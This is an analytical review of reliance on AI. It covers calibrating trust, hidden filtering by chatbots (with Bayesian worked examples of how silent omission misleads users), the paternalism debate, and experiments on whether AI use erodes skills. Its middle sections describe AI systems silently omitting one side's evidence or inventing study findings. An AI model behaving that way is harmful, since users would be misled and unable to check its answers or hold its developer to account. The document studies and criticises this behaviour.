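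The examples also assume that the user knows how often the AI is right, and a single average isn't enough. Suppose 80 of the 100 questions are everyday ones, of which the AI gets 78 right, and 20 are specialist ones, of which it gets 12 right. That is still 90% overall. A user who is right 70% of the time on both kinds does best by following the AI on everyday questions and relying on her own judgement on specialist ones, which gets her 92 right answers. If she does the opposite, perhaps because specialist questions seem better left to a machine, she gets 68, fewer than the 70 she would get without the AI. Published tests could help her, and Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to demonstrate their competence in ways that others can verify.

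Finally, the user has to be able to find out when the AI is wrong. Clark and Chalmers wondered what Otto would believe if someone tampered with his notebook, and researchers at the University of Waterloo have since tested something similar. According to New Scientist, volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers added a word to the list and showed it to them again, the volunteers were highly confident that the word had been there all along.

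An AI's errors can escape notice in the same way. If its accuracy on some subject fell from 90% to 60% and the user never noticed the mistakes, she would keep deferring to it and do worse than she could have done alone. Careful reflection might not reveal the problem. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, holds that the only test of a belief is whether it survives reflection on everything else in one's mind, but the AI may have supplied much of that too. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, makes the related point that people who hear only views like their own remain free to change their minds but may never encounter a reason to.

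The division of labour therefore benefits only people whose trust is calibrated for each kind of question and who revise it when the AI changes. Only experiments can settle whether people's trust is calibrated.

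## The case that hidden filtering does harm that accumulates

Critics of hidden filtering argue that people often can't tell when their trust in an AI is misplaced, because an answer doesn't show what the system or its developer left out. Each answer may leave a user with only a slightly mistaken belief or slightly less ability to check claims, but these harms add up because the user can't see and correct them.

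Hidden filtering can harm users in three ways. They may form biased beliefs because the evidence they see leans one way. They may lose the ability to check answers because they no longer see the sources or no longer know how the system behaves. And they may be unable to hold the intermediary to account because they can't complain about omissions they haven't noticed. A user can suffer one of these harms without the others. For example, she may be unable to check a chatbot's answers even if it has never misled her.

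### Where the idea comes from

The phrase has no single settled source. Its parts come from separate debates, one of them in the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know everything about it that is relevant to accepting the result. The process is essentially opaque if a being like her could never know all of this, as with a simulation that runs too many steps for any human to follow.

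Opacity on this definition depends on the observer. If a developer instructs a chatbot to avoid a topic, the instruction is opaque to users but not to the developer. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this "shallow opacity" and treats it as a form of power over users. Developers could publish their instructions, but a slant that a model picked up in training may be hidden from them too, so they may be unable to disclose it.

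The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain described how such ignorance builds up in *The New Yorker* in 2019 and at greater length in *Intellectual Debt* (2022). Society takes on intellectual debt when it uses answers that work without knowing why they work. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. Zittrain thinks machine learning adds to this debt much faster, at a "quiet, compounding price". One danger is that nobody can predict how an unexplained system will handle unusual cases. MIT students altered a photo of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to people, but Google's image recognition system classified it as guacamole. Another danger is that engineers build a model into a larger system and forget about it while its training data go out of date.

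Aspirin also suggests that the debt can do little harm. People could take it for almost a century without knowing how it worked because they could tell whether the headache went away. Someone who asks a chatbot about a disputed point of history has no similar way to tell whether the answer is right.

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that opaque algorithms can reduce people's control over their own lives. If an algorithm turns down a job applicant because of her weak references and she never learns why, she can't fix them. That harms her autonomy even if the algorithm is accurate and fair. The argument requires only that people can learn which causes affected the outcome. A judge or a hiring committee can usually tell them that, even though, as critics point out, nobody understands how a judge's brain works. Vaassen is writing about decisions made about people,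 but the argument carries over fairly well to answers given to them, because a user who doesn't know that her chatbot avoids a subject has no reason to look elsewhere.

The closest recent idea is "calibration debt", which *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) defines as a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance they have independent grounds for. Each satisfactory answer makes people rely on the system a little more, while serious failures may be too rare to bring their reliance back down. This prediction is plausible, but testing it would require following users over time.

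### A worked example

A filter can mislead even someone who reasons correctly, as a calculation shows. Suppose a user starts at even odds on a false claim. Of 100 pieces of evidence, 40 favour the claim and 60 oppose it, since even false claims usually have some evidence for them. Each favourable item multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each opposing item divides them by 1.5, which is the correct weight if each item has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth (0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5).

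If she sees everything, 40 of the opposing items cancel the 40 favourable ones, leaving 20 opposing items. Her odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1 against the claim, which is the right conclusion.

Now suppose an intermediary silently drops each opposing item with probability one half, and 30 of the 60 disappear. She sees 40 items in favour and 30 against, a net 10 in favour. Her odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1 in favour, so she is 98% sure of something false. Her only mistake was to assume that the items she saw were a fair sample, since each was genuine and she gave it its proper weight.

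The error grows with use. After the first tenth of the evidence, she has seen four items in favour and three against, and her odds are only 1.5 to 1. Random errors tend to cancel out as more evidence comes in, but a filter that always favours the same side moves her further from the truth with every batch.

A user who knows the rule can correct for it. She has to ask what she would expect to see in each case:

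- If the claim were true, 60 items in 100 would favour it and 40 would oppose it, of which she would see 20. So 60 of the 80 visible items, or 3/4, would be favourable.
- If the claim were false, 40 items would favour it and she would see 30 of the 60 against. So 40 of the 70 visible items, or 4/7, would be favourable.
- Each favourable item should therefore multiply her odds by (3/4) / (4/7) = 1.3125, and each opposing item by (1/4) / (3/7) = 0.5833.
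- With 40 favourable items and 30 opposing ones, her odds are 1.3125⁴⁰ × 0.5833³⁰, which is about 1/200, or 200 to 1 against.

She reaches the right conclusion, though less firmly than if she had seen everything. If she also knew there were originally 100 items, she could work out that the missing 30 all opposed the claim, and her odds would return to 3,300 to 1.

| Evidence that exists | User sees all of it | User doesn't know about the filter | User knows the rule |
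|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 2.3 to 1 against | 1.5 to 1 in favour | 1.7 to 1 against |
| 50 items | 58 to 1 against | 7.6 to 1 in favour | 14 to 1 against |
| 100 items | 3,300 to 1 against | 58 to 1 in favour | 200 to 1 against |

Suspecting a filter is much less useful than knowing about one. Suppose she thinks the intermediary is equally likely to filter in this way or to show her everything. After the same 70 items, she ends up close to even odds on whether the claim is true. She would see about 60% favourable items if the claim were true and nothing were filtered, and about 57% if it were false and the filter were on. Seventy items are far too few to tell these apart.

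The reasoning follows Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) and Davis's *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), two essays from the online forum LessWrong. In their example, a coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, but nobody knows which side. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If she picked those three flips in advance, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%. If she chose to report every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is 6%. Yudkowsky also warns against using filtering as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments, because selected evidence still has to count for something.

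### Selection by propagandists and by journalists

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) found the same effect in a more elaborate simulation based on the tobacco industry. In 1954 an industry committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors and other influential people, emphasizing research that was favourable to cigarettes. In the simulation, scientists compare two treatments, one slightly better than the other, and share their results. Policy makers start out sceptical of the better treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on real results, but only those that happen to favour the worse treatment.

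For many settings of the model, the scientists settled on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the falsehood, even though nobody faked or suppressed any studies. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to fool. Weatherall and colleagues concluded that selective sharing can work better than fraud and is less risky for the propagandist.

They also found that journalists who try to be fair to both sides can unintentionally have a similar effect. In the worked example, if an AI always presented equal numbers of points for and against the claim, its user would stay at even odds forever, although the evidence runs 60 to 40 against it. A well-intentioned developer could mislead people in this way by training a chatbot to sound balanced on every question.

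The simulation and the worked example both assume that people take what they receive at face value. Both show that hidden selection could do serious damage, but not that any current chatbot does. The assumption that half of the opposing evidence is dropped is also invented, and half is high for an intermediary with no reason to favor one side.

### When filtering is harmless

Much filtering does no lasting harm. By the same arithmetic, if an intermediary drops half the items on each side, 20 in favour and 30 against remain, and the user ends at 58 to 1 against the claim. That is the right direction, even though she has seen fewer items than the user who wrongly ended at 58 to 1 in favour.

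A user can also reach the right conclusion despite a mild slant. With these numbers, she goes wrong only if the intermediary drops more than a third of the evidence against the claim. If it drops a fifth, she sees 40 items for the claim and 48 against it, and ends at about 26 to 1 against. She is less sure than she should be, but more use still brings her closer to the truth. If the evidence were more evenly split, a smaller slant would be enough to mislead her.

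Other sources also help, but only if they don't omit the same evidence. If she got more than a third of the evidence directly and the rest through the filter that drops half, the direct evidence would outweigh the slant. Davis points out that readers can allow for one reporter's bias by comparing her with other reporters, but not for a bias they all share. Several chatbots trained on similar text and under similar commercial pressures might well omit the same things.

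Experience can undo a false impression if it comes soon enough. *A model of behavioral manipulation* (2023) considers a platform that knows more than its users about which products look better than they are. This knowledge benefits users when the misleading appearance fades quickly, because they soon learn what they have bought. When it lasts, the platform can profit by steering them towards worse products. By this reasoning, a slanted restaurant recommendation should do less lasting damage than a slanted account of a war.

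Unwarranted trust can leave someone worse off than having no source at all. The user who knew nothing about the filter would have stayed at even odds if she had never asked. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) models how people judge the credibility of online information and finds that trusting a weak AI signal too much made the simulated population less accurate than it would have been without AI. Trusting a strong signal too little only wasted the information.

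### Checking answers and challenging them

The worked example covers only biased belief, but users could also lose the ability to check an intermediary even if its answers were accurate. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, give the example of a question about what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. A good system reports the findings if the study exists, but a bad system may invent findings that read just as well if it doesn't. Someone who sees only the text, and for whom checking is impractical, cannot reliably tell which has happened. Mason and Anand prove this within a formal model. The proof depends on checking being impractical, since anyone who can search for Dr. Yamamoto avoids the problem. They also stress that showing users only text is a design choice, because developers could expose other signals from inside the model.

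A study that an AI leaves out is harder to catch than one it makes up, because readers can look up the made-up study by name but don't know what to search for when a study is missing.

Users can also learn what a system is good at by using it for months. *Update Opacity* (2026) argues that unannounced changes to the system disrupt this. A user who has learned that her chatbot is reliable on tax questions doesn't know whether it still is after an update, and she may have no idea when her knowledge went out of date.

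Opacity also makes it harder to learn from failures. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, compares AI with aircraft, which carry recorders so that investigators can reconstruct a crash. He argues that language models have nothing equivalent, so people learn less from each mistake. Kenny Easwaran, a reader of his post, replied that relying on human experts is opaque in much the same way, and Schliesser agreed. Another reader replied that a ruler can at least send an auditor to ask officials what they did.

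The best-documented example of lost accountability comes from health insurance. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (Cofone, 2026) describes nH Predict, which a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after an illness or operation. A Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool was introduced. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed.

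Patients probably appealed the most doubtful denials, so this doesn't mean that nine in ten of all denials were wrong. But no single patient could have seen that denials had doubled, because the pattern was visible only in the company's records. A court ordered the company to hand over internal documents in March 2026, after years of litigation. These patients at least knew that they had lost their coverage, while a person who receives a quietly edited answer doesn't know that there is anything to appeal.

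Outsiders can do some of the checking that individual users can't. Grossman and colleagues found which publishers were missing from Gemini's answers without needing Google's cooperation. Such audits can reveal a pattern of omission without explaining it, and they work best when the auditors already have some idea of what might be missing. They would be less useful against a filter that treated each user differently.

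### The defence of managed output

Defenders of managed output argue that giving people more evidence doesn't always make their beliefs more accurate. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made this case in 1991 with the example of a judge who keeps hearsay and past convictions from a jury. Jurors tend to give such evidence too much weight, so they may reach the truth more often without it. Philosophers call this kind of interference epistemic paternalism. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, defines it as interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting her, in order to benefit her as an inquirer. He accepts it for juries but doubts it should spread much further.

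The defence works in the example above if the user misjudges evidence. Suppose she finds the 40 misleading items so vivid that each one doubles her odds on the false claim when it should multiply them by 1.5. If she sees everything, she ends at about 30 to 1 in favour of the claim. If the intermediary drops half of the misleading items, she correctly rejects the claim, at about 35,000 to 1 against.

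But filtering helps only if the developer is right about which side is correct. If the developer is mistaken, the same policy hides evidence for the truth, and every user receives the same slant. Even when the developer is right, a user who weighs evidence properly gains almost nothing. Dropping half of the misleading items would move her odds against the claim from 3,300 to 1 to about 11 million to 1, which would rarely change what she does. The case for paternalism therefore depends on users judging the evidence poorly and the developer judging it well on the question at hand.

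Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, argues that the paternalist must also know what else the person knows. In his example, which uses characters from the board game Clue, Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green and wants Peacock to believe it. He doesn't tell her that Scarlett was seen leaving the mansion that evening, because he thinks Peacock would give it too much weight. Peacock reaches the right conclusion about the murder. But she also knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts. If Mustard had told her about Scarlett leaving, she would have realized that Scarlett was helping Wadsworth with an insurance fraud, which Mustard never considered.

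Joshi calls this an epistemic spillover, and thinks it is hardest to avoid on policy questions, which cut across many fields. A climate scientist who withholds a finding to protect public confidence in climate science may distort what people believe about the economics of climate policy, which is outside her expertise. The problem is worse for a developer that sets one rule for hundreds of millions of people who know different things.

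Unlike a judge or a newspaper, a chatbot can ask users what they want. Simpson imagines someone in a library who hides an unreliable book about the Vietnam War from a novice. This may help her, but if her interest turns to something else, such as war photography, the book might have been a good place to start. The person who hid it could have asked what she wanted to know. A chatbot can ask in seconds, or show her the book with a warning, so it has little excuse for deciding on her behalf.

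Some philosophers think paternalism is the wrong charge. *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users* (Donohue, 2023) discusses Facebook's 2019 decision to lower the ranking of links to sites that got far more of their visitors from Facebook than from the rest of the web, which is often a sign of fake news. Other philosophers had called this justified paternalism. Donohue answers that a company wrongs its users by taking over decisions that properly belong to them, not merely by taking their interests into account. She also argues that users and society have a strong claim to some control over how such platforms work. That control would be hard to exercise over a filter that nobody outside the company knew about.

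Two other defences of filtering don't depend on improving anyone's beliefs. One is that withholding dangerous material, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, protects other people. Joshi treats this as a separate motive for censorship, and his objections to paternalism don't apply to it, since a person who wants to build a weapon may understand the evidence well.

The other defence is that every summary omits something. Joshi accepts this and doesn't count an ordinary summary as interference. His test is whether the summary represents the evidence fairly enough for people to draw their own conclusions. If the research on a subject supports two broad claims, and researchers present only one to lead the public to a particular conclusion, that is interference, even if the conclusion is true. The test has grey areas. For example, Joshi isn't sure what to think about a finding that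 appears only in footnote 38.

### Open refusal and silent omission

In an open refusal, an AI tells the user that it is withholding something and roughly what kind of thing it is. In a silent omission, it gives an incomplete answer that reads as though it were complete. The arguments for managed output justify open refusal much better than silent omission.

Dangerous material is the clearest case. A chatbot that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen protects the public just as well if it admits that it is declining. The user then knows what was withheld, and if she is a vaccine researcher with a legitimate need, she can ask elsewhere or complain. There are exceptions, such as when a chatbot explains nine steps of a process and its refusal to explain the tenth shows which step matters most. The chatbot could avoid this by declining the whole request, or the developer could publish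 a general rule about what its systems leave out. Davis, who writes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", similarly suggests that people who avoid certain topics for fear of punishment can still tell others how they choose what to report.

Cofone thinks companies overuse the argument that people would exploit a published rule, and that they can often reveal the useful facts without giving away anything sensitive. A company could publish how often its system withholds material on each subject, and let independent auditors see the detailed rules in confidence. Without an outside check, nobody can tell whether an omission protects the public or the company's reputation.

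The argument from summaries justifies undisclosed omissions if they are even-handed, but not if the answer omits mainly one side. No one could list everything a 200-word answer leaves out, and a user who sees a fair sample doesn't need the list.

Of the three defences, only paternalism gives much reason for not telling users about the filtering, because a user who knows that an AI is hiding evidence against a claim may allow for it or look for the evidence herself. The jury example supports this secrecy less than it seems to, because the rules of evidence are public, lawyers for both sides usually know what the judge has excluded, and a higher court can review the decision. Silent omission by an AI has none of these safeguards unless someone builds them.

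An admission also has to be specific to be useful. Suppose the user in the worked example learns that 30 items are missing, but not which side they were on. If she assumes they were like the ones she saw, her odds stay at 58 to 1 in favour of a falsehood. She would learn even less from a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. Experiments are needed to find out whether people make good use of better notices, but patients rarely appealed against nH Predict, which is a reason not to expect too much.

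Withholding part of an answer without saying so can be acceptable if the user agreed to the rule beforehand. For example, a student might choose a tutoring program that hides full solutions until she has tried the problem. She doesn't need a reminder every time, because she knows what kind of material is hidden and can switch the setting off.

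## Do people reason worse once the AI is taken away?

To test whether people reason worse after using an AI, researchers let some people use one, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it. Several well-known experiments have found that the AI users then do worse. Others, including one of the most closely supervised, have found that they do better. The question matters for tutoring programs that hide solutions until a student has tried the problem, which are worth using only if seeing the solution immediately would harm the student.

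### Three explanations for the same gap

Someone who does worse than other people once the AI is gone may have lost a skill that she used to have. She may instead have missed the chance to gain one, because the AI did the work that was teaching everyone else. Or she may be in a slump that will pass by the next day, having just lost a tool she had got used to. These invented scores, in percent, show how easy it is to confuse the three:

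| Explanation | Before | Just after the AI is removed | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill never gained | AI 60, no AI 60 | AI 60, no AI 70 | AI 60, no AI 70 |
| Skill lost | AI 70, no AI 70 | AI 60, no AI 70 | AI 60, no AI 70 |
| Brief slump | AI 70, no AI 70 | AI 60, no AI 70 | AI 70, no AI 70 |

A single test just after the AI is removed gives the same result in every row, 60 against 70. Researchers also need a test beforehand to tell whether people lost a skill or never gained it, and a later test to tell whether the drop is temporary. Few experiments include both.

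### Ten minutes with an AI

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, while a control group worked alone throughout. GPT-5 was preloaded with the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?" The sidebar then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%.

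This comparison was unfair to the AI group. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But people with the AI could solve three by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with AI, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

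Liu and colleagues corrected this in the second experiment, with 667 people, by using a short pretest to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the controls a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, and removed it when they removed the AI from the other group. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the controls 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the controls 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

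The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance test. After five questions with or without AI, 201 people were given three more to do without it. The AI group answered 76% correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. In all three experiments, skipping explains at most about half of the gap in correct answers, even if the AI users would have got every extra skipped question right. The rest came from wrong answers.

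In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the controls. People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these scores don't establish that hints are safe and answers are not. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used it at all, solved 89%. Like the controls, they had worked without AI, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start. Similar differences could explain part of the gap between people who wanted answers and people who wanted hints. The groups did equally well on the pretest, but it had only three easy problems.

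The participants who had used the AI probably hadn't lost a skill, since ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. The controls had practised on 11 or 12 problems by the time of the test, which may explain some of their lead on fractions. Practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading result, because five questions would hardly improve an adult's reading. A drop in effort fits better. Liu and colleagues had told participants that their pay didn't depend on how many questions they got right, so people who had just lost the AI had little reason to try hard. The experiments included no later test, so they can't show whether the effect lasted even an hour.

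### Learning something new

Studies of students mostly concern skills the students never gained. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 as an aid for maths practice in an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils. Pupils who used plain GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the controls on the practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam without it. Another group used a tutor version that gave hints instead of solutions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that, compared with the controls, this group scored 127% higher in practice and did not do detectably worse on the exam.

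Bastani and colleagues assigned the two versions at random, so their experiment is better evidence than Liu and colleagues' that hints do less harm than answers. It could still have missed a small loss, so it doesn't prove that the tutor was harmless. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the same experiment, suggests that pupils with plain GPT-4 used it as a "crutch".

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, an add-on for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two exercises, and half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. They then took a quiz without AI, on which the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, although all of them finished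 the exercises and four of the 26 others ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the exercises and had to fix them alone. Since nobody in the experiment had used Trio before, the AI users can't have lost any skill at it.

Shen and Tamkin also found it hard to keep a control group from using AI. In an early trial, 35% of the people told to work without it used it anyway, and about 25% still did after clearer warnings. They switched to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their controls not to use AI, but any who ignored the request could have kept using it for the final questions, when people who had depended on the sidebar had just lost access to it. That would make the harm look larger than it was.

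Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* has the longest gap between studying and testing. He gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a short presentation about AI, and randomly assigned half to use ChatGPT. About 45 days later, he invited them back without saying why and gave them a 20-question test. The 43 ChatGPT users who came back averaged 57.5%, and the 42 other students averaged 68.5%.

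Barcaui's result is the best experimental sign of a lasting difference, since a slump can't last 45 days, but it is hard to interpret. He didn't test students when they finished studying, so the ChatGPT users may have learned less or forgotten more. His graph shows their knowledge fading faster, but only because he assumed that both groups started at 100%. Each student also prepared one topic but was tested on all of them, so some questions may have had little to do with how the student had studied. Finally, Barcaui didn't check whether the control group avoided AI. If some of them used it anyway, as Shen and Tamkin's early participants did, the true gap may be larger.

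### A trial in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. Half could use any AI and had a ChatGPT account open. The others had ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia. Two supervisors watched each room.

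On a test without AI straight afterwards, the control group got 56.3% right and the AI group scored 6.7 points higher. A week later, 204 of the students took a second, unannounced test. Both groups had forgotten some of the material, but the AI group still scored 5.1 points above the control group's 49.5%. Both leads equal 0.27 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about 61% of the control group. About a third of the students allowed to use AI never did, so the effect on those who used it was probably larger.

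The essays followed a different pattern. In the first session, the AI group's essays were only slightly better, and the difference could be due to chance. When both groups wrote without AI a week later, the students who had AI in the first session wrote essays that were clearer and more relevant to the question. If the AI had only helped while students were using it, their advantage should have been largest in the first session.

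This trial also has weaknesses. Students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for up to a third of the group's lead on it. This is less of a concern for the second test, which both groups took under the same conditions. The tests had only five and ten questions, and if AI had no effect, chance would still produce a lead as large as either one about once in 30 or 40 trials. Students with the lowest college grades or SAT scores gained almost nothing.

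### Why the trials disagree

All the results are in standard deviations, which makes them easier to compare. A minus sign means that people who had used AI did worse without it than people who never had it.

| Trial | People | When they took the test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Straight away | −0.74 |
| Barcaui | 85 | 45 days later | −0.68 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | Straight away | −0.42 |
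| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | 585 | Straight away | −0.20 |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain GPT-4 | Nearly 1,000 in all groups | Later exam | −0.19 |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Straight away | +0.27 |
| Contractor and Reyes | 204 | A week later | +0.27 |

Among the trials that found harm, those with more participants found smaller effects. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this, but small trials also tend to overestimate effects. With so few people, only a large difference counts as statistically significant, and significant results are easier to publish. The two largest trials suggest a modest harm of about 0.2 standard deviations, which would place an average AI user at about the 42nd percentile of the control group. Bastani and colleagues' 17% sounds larger because it is a percentage of the control group's score.

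Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. That average is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots, because many of the experiments tested AI that researchers had built or restricted for teaching. It could also be too high, for the same reason that small trials exaggerate harm. Fan cites a review of AI in maths education that found substantial publication bias, and another in which only 21% of the 56 studies were judged large enough. Contractor and Reyes mention two other experiments that measured retention, both of which found gains, but they leave out Barcaui's.

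The trials probably disagree partly because they tested different kinds of learning, and not only because of chance and publication bias. People get better at fractions by practicing them, and an AI that supplies the answers removes the practice. Students who are new to gene editing first need to understand how it works, and an AI can explain that. At Middlebury, 57% of the students with AI access asked it to explain concepts and 31% had it draft text. The AI group spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. Many of them seem to have used the AI for some of the writing, which left more time for the parts of the task that taught them the material.

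Time may matter just as much. Contractor and Reyes kept all the students in the room for about an hour, and those with AI spent as long learning as those without. Barcaui's students worked in their own time, and those with ChatGPT reported studying for an average of 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the others. Adjusting for study time reduced the gap between the groups from 11 points to 6.5.

Both results could therefore be right. At Middlebury, the control group's scores rose by about 26 points during the session and AI added another 6.7, so students with AI learned roughly a quarter more in the same time. If they had also studied 45% less, as Barcaui's students did, and if learning is proportional to time, they would have learned about 30% less than the controls. This estimate combines two very different experiments, but it shows how students could learn more per hour with AI and still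 learn less in total. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result doesn't mean widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

### Does it depend on how people use it?

In most of these trials, people who asked for explanations later did better than people who asked for finished work. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 AI users into six styles of use. Twelve had relied on the AI to write or fix their code, and their groups averaged under 40% on the quiz. The other 12 had asked for explanations or concepts, sometimes along with code, and their groups averaged 65% or more, about the same as programmers without AI. But each style had only two to seven people, which is far too few to compare one style with another.

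Contractor and Reyes found a similar contrast in essays. Students who had the AI do the work wrote much better essays with it, by 0.54 standard deviations, but had no advantage a week later without it. The contrast in test scores was weaker. A week later, students who had used the AI to support their own work scored 0.29 standard deviations above the controls, and those who had let it do the work scored 0.19 above. The samples are too small to show a difference between these two groups.

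Fan points out that researchers have randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI, but never to different ways of using it. People who ask for explanations may simply be more curious or capable. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take this concern seriously. The study tested 132 American graduates before, during and after access to a simulated AI, using logic puzzles that required them to put six objects in the right order. People who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for people with similar starting scores who had asked for no help.

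When Wu and colleagues compared the groups they had assigned at random, an AI that revealed three of the six positions did no detectable harm on average. The better puzzle-solvers used this AI later and more selectively, so the apparent harm from heavy use may partly reflect people who would have learned slowly anyway. An AI that revealed only one position seemed to do more harm, though the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, giving people less help isn't always safer. Most participants improved during the experiment, so those who fell behind hadn't necessarily got worse.

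A much-discussed study by Kosmyna and colleagues, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), examined how much effort people make while writing essays with an AI assistant. It used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Liu and colleagues count it among the studies limited by small samples. Even with a larger sample, brain recordings wouldn't be a test of lasting harm, because people can make less effort while they have help and still be able to write an essay alone.

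### Three years of maths homework

Experiments last minutes or weeks, but students have had chatbots since late 2022. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of this longer access in records from ALEKS, an online maths program. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require students to manipulate a graph on screen.

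Across 3.2 million interactions, time spent on word problems fell relative to time spent on graph problems after ChatGPT appeared. By 2025 it was down 26.9% in college courses and 31.3% in high-school courses, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. In separate data from college placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised. This suggests they were using AI and hadn't just become quicker at maths.

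The evidence that students learned less is much weaker. It comes from 6,698 answers to randomly chosen questions in supervised placement tests. The odds of a right answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems, but the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. If students had been getting 60% of the questions right, a 25% fall in the odds would bring that down to about 53%.

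In unsupervised tests, the odds of a right answer on word problems rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use explains why scores rose in unsupervised tests and fell in supervised ones. But the two changes could have different causes. Students may have used chatbots in the unsupervised tests, while something else, such as weaker reading among recent students, made word problems harder in the supervised ones. The researchers couldn't observe AI use, and they measured study time in a different group of students from the one that took the placement tests. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

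If Rismanchian and colleagues are right, many of these students failed to gain a skill. The records can't show whether anyone lost one.

### Doctors who worked without AI again

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

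These doctors already had the skill, so if the fall is real, it can't be a failure to learn. But the AI was not assigned at random, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning that found no other direct study of the question, points out that the doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the two periods, or that detection may have been changing for other reasons. Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have been less alert when it was off rather than less skilled.

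A newer Norwegian study did not find a loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
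| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after AI use, and so no evidence that the doctors had lost skill or learned anything lasting from the AI.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12% rise. The Polish data, after adjustment, imply a fall of between 11% and 47%. A fall of 15% or 20% would be consistent with both. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

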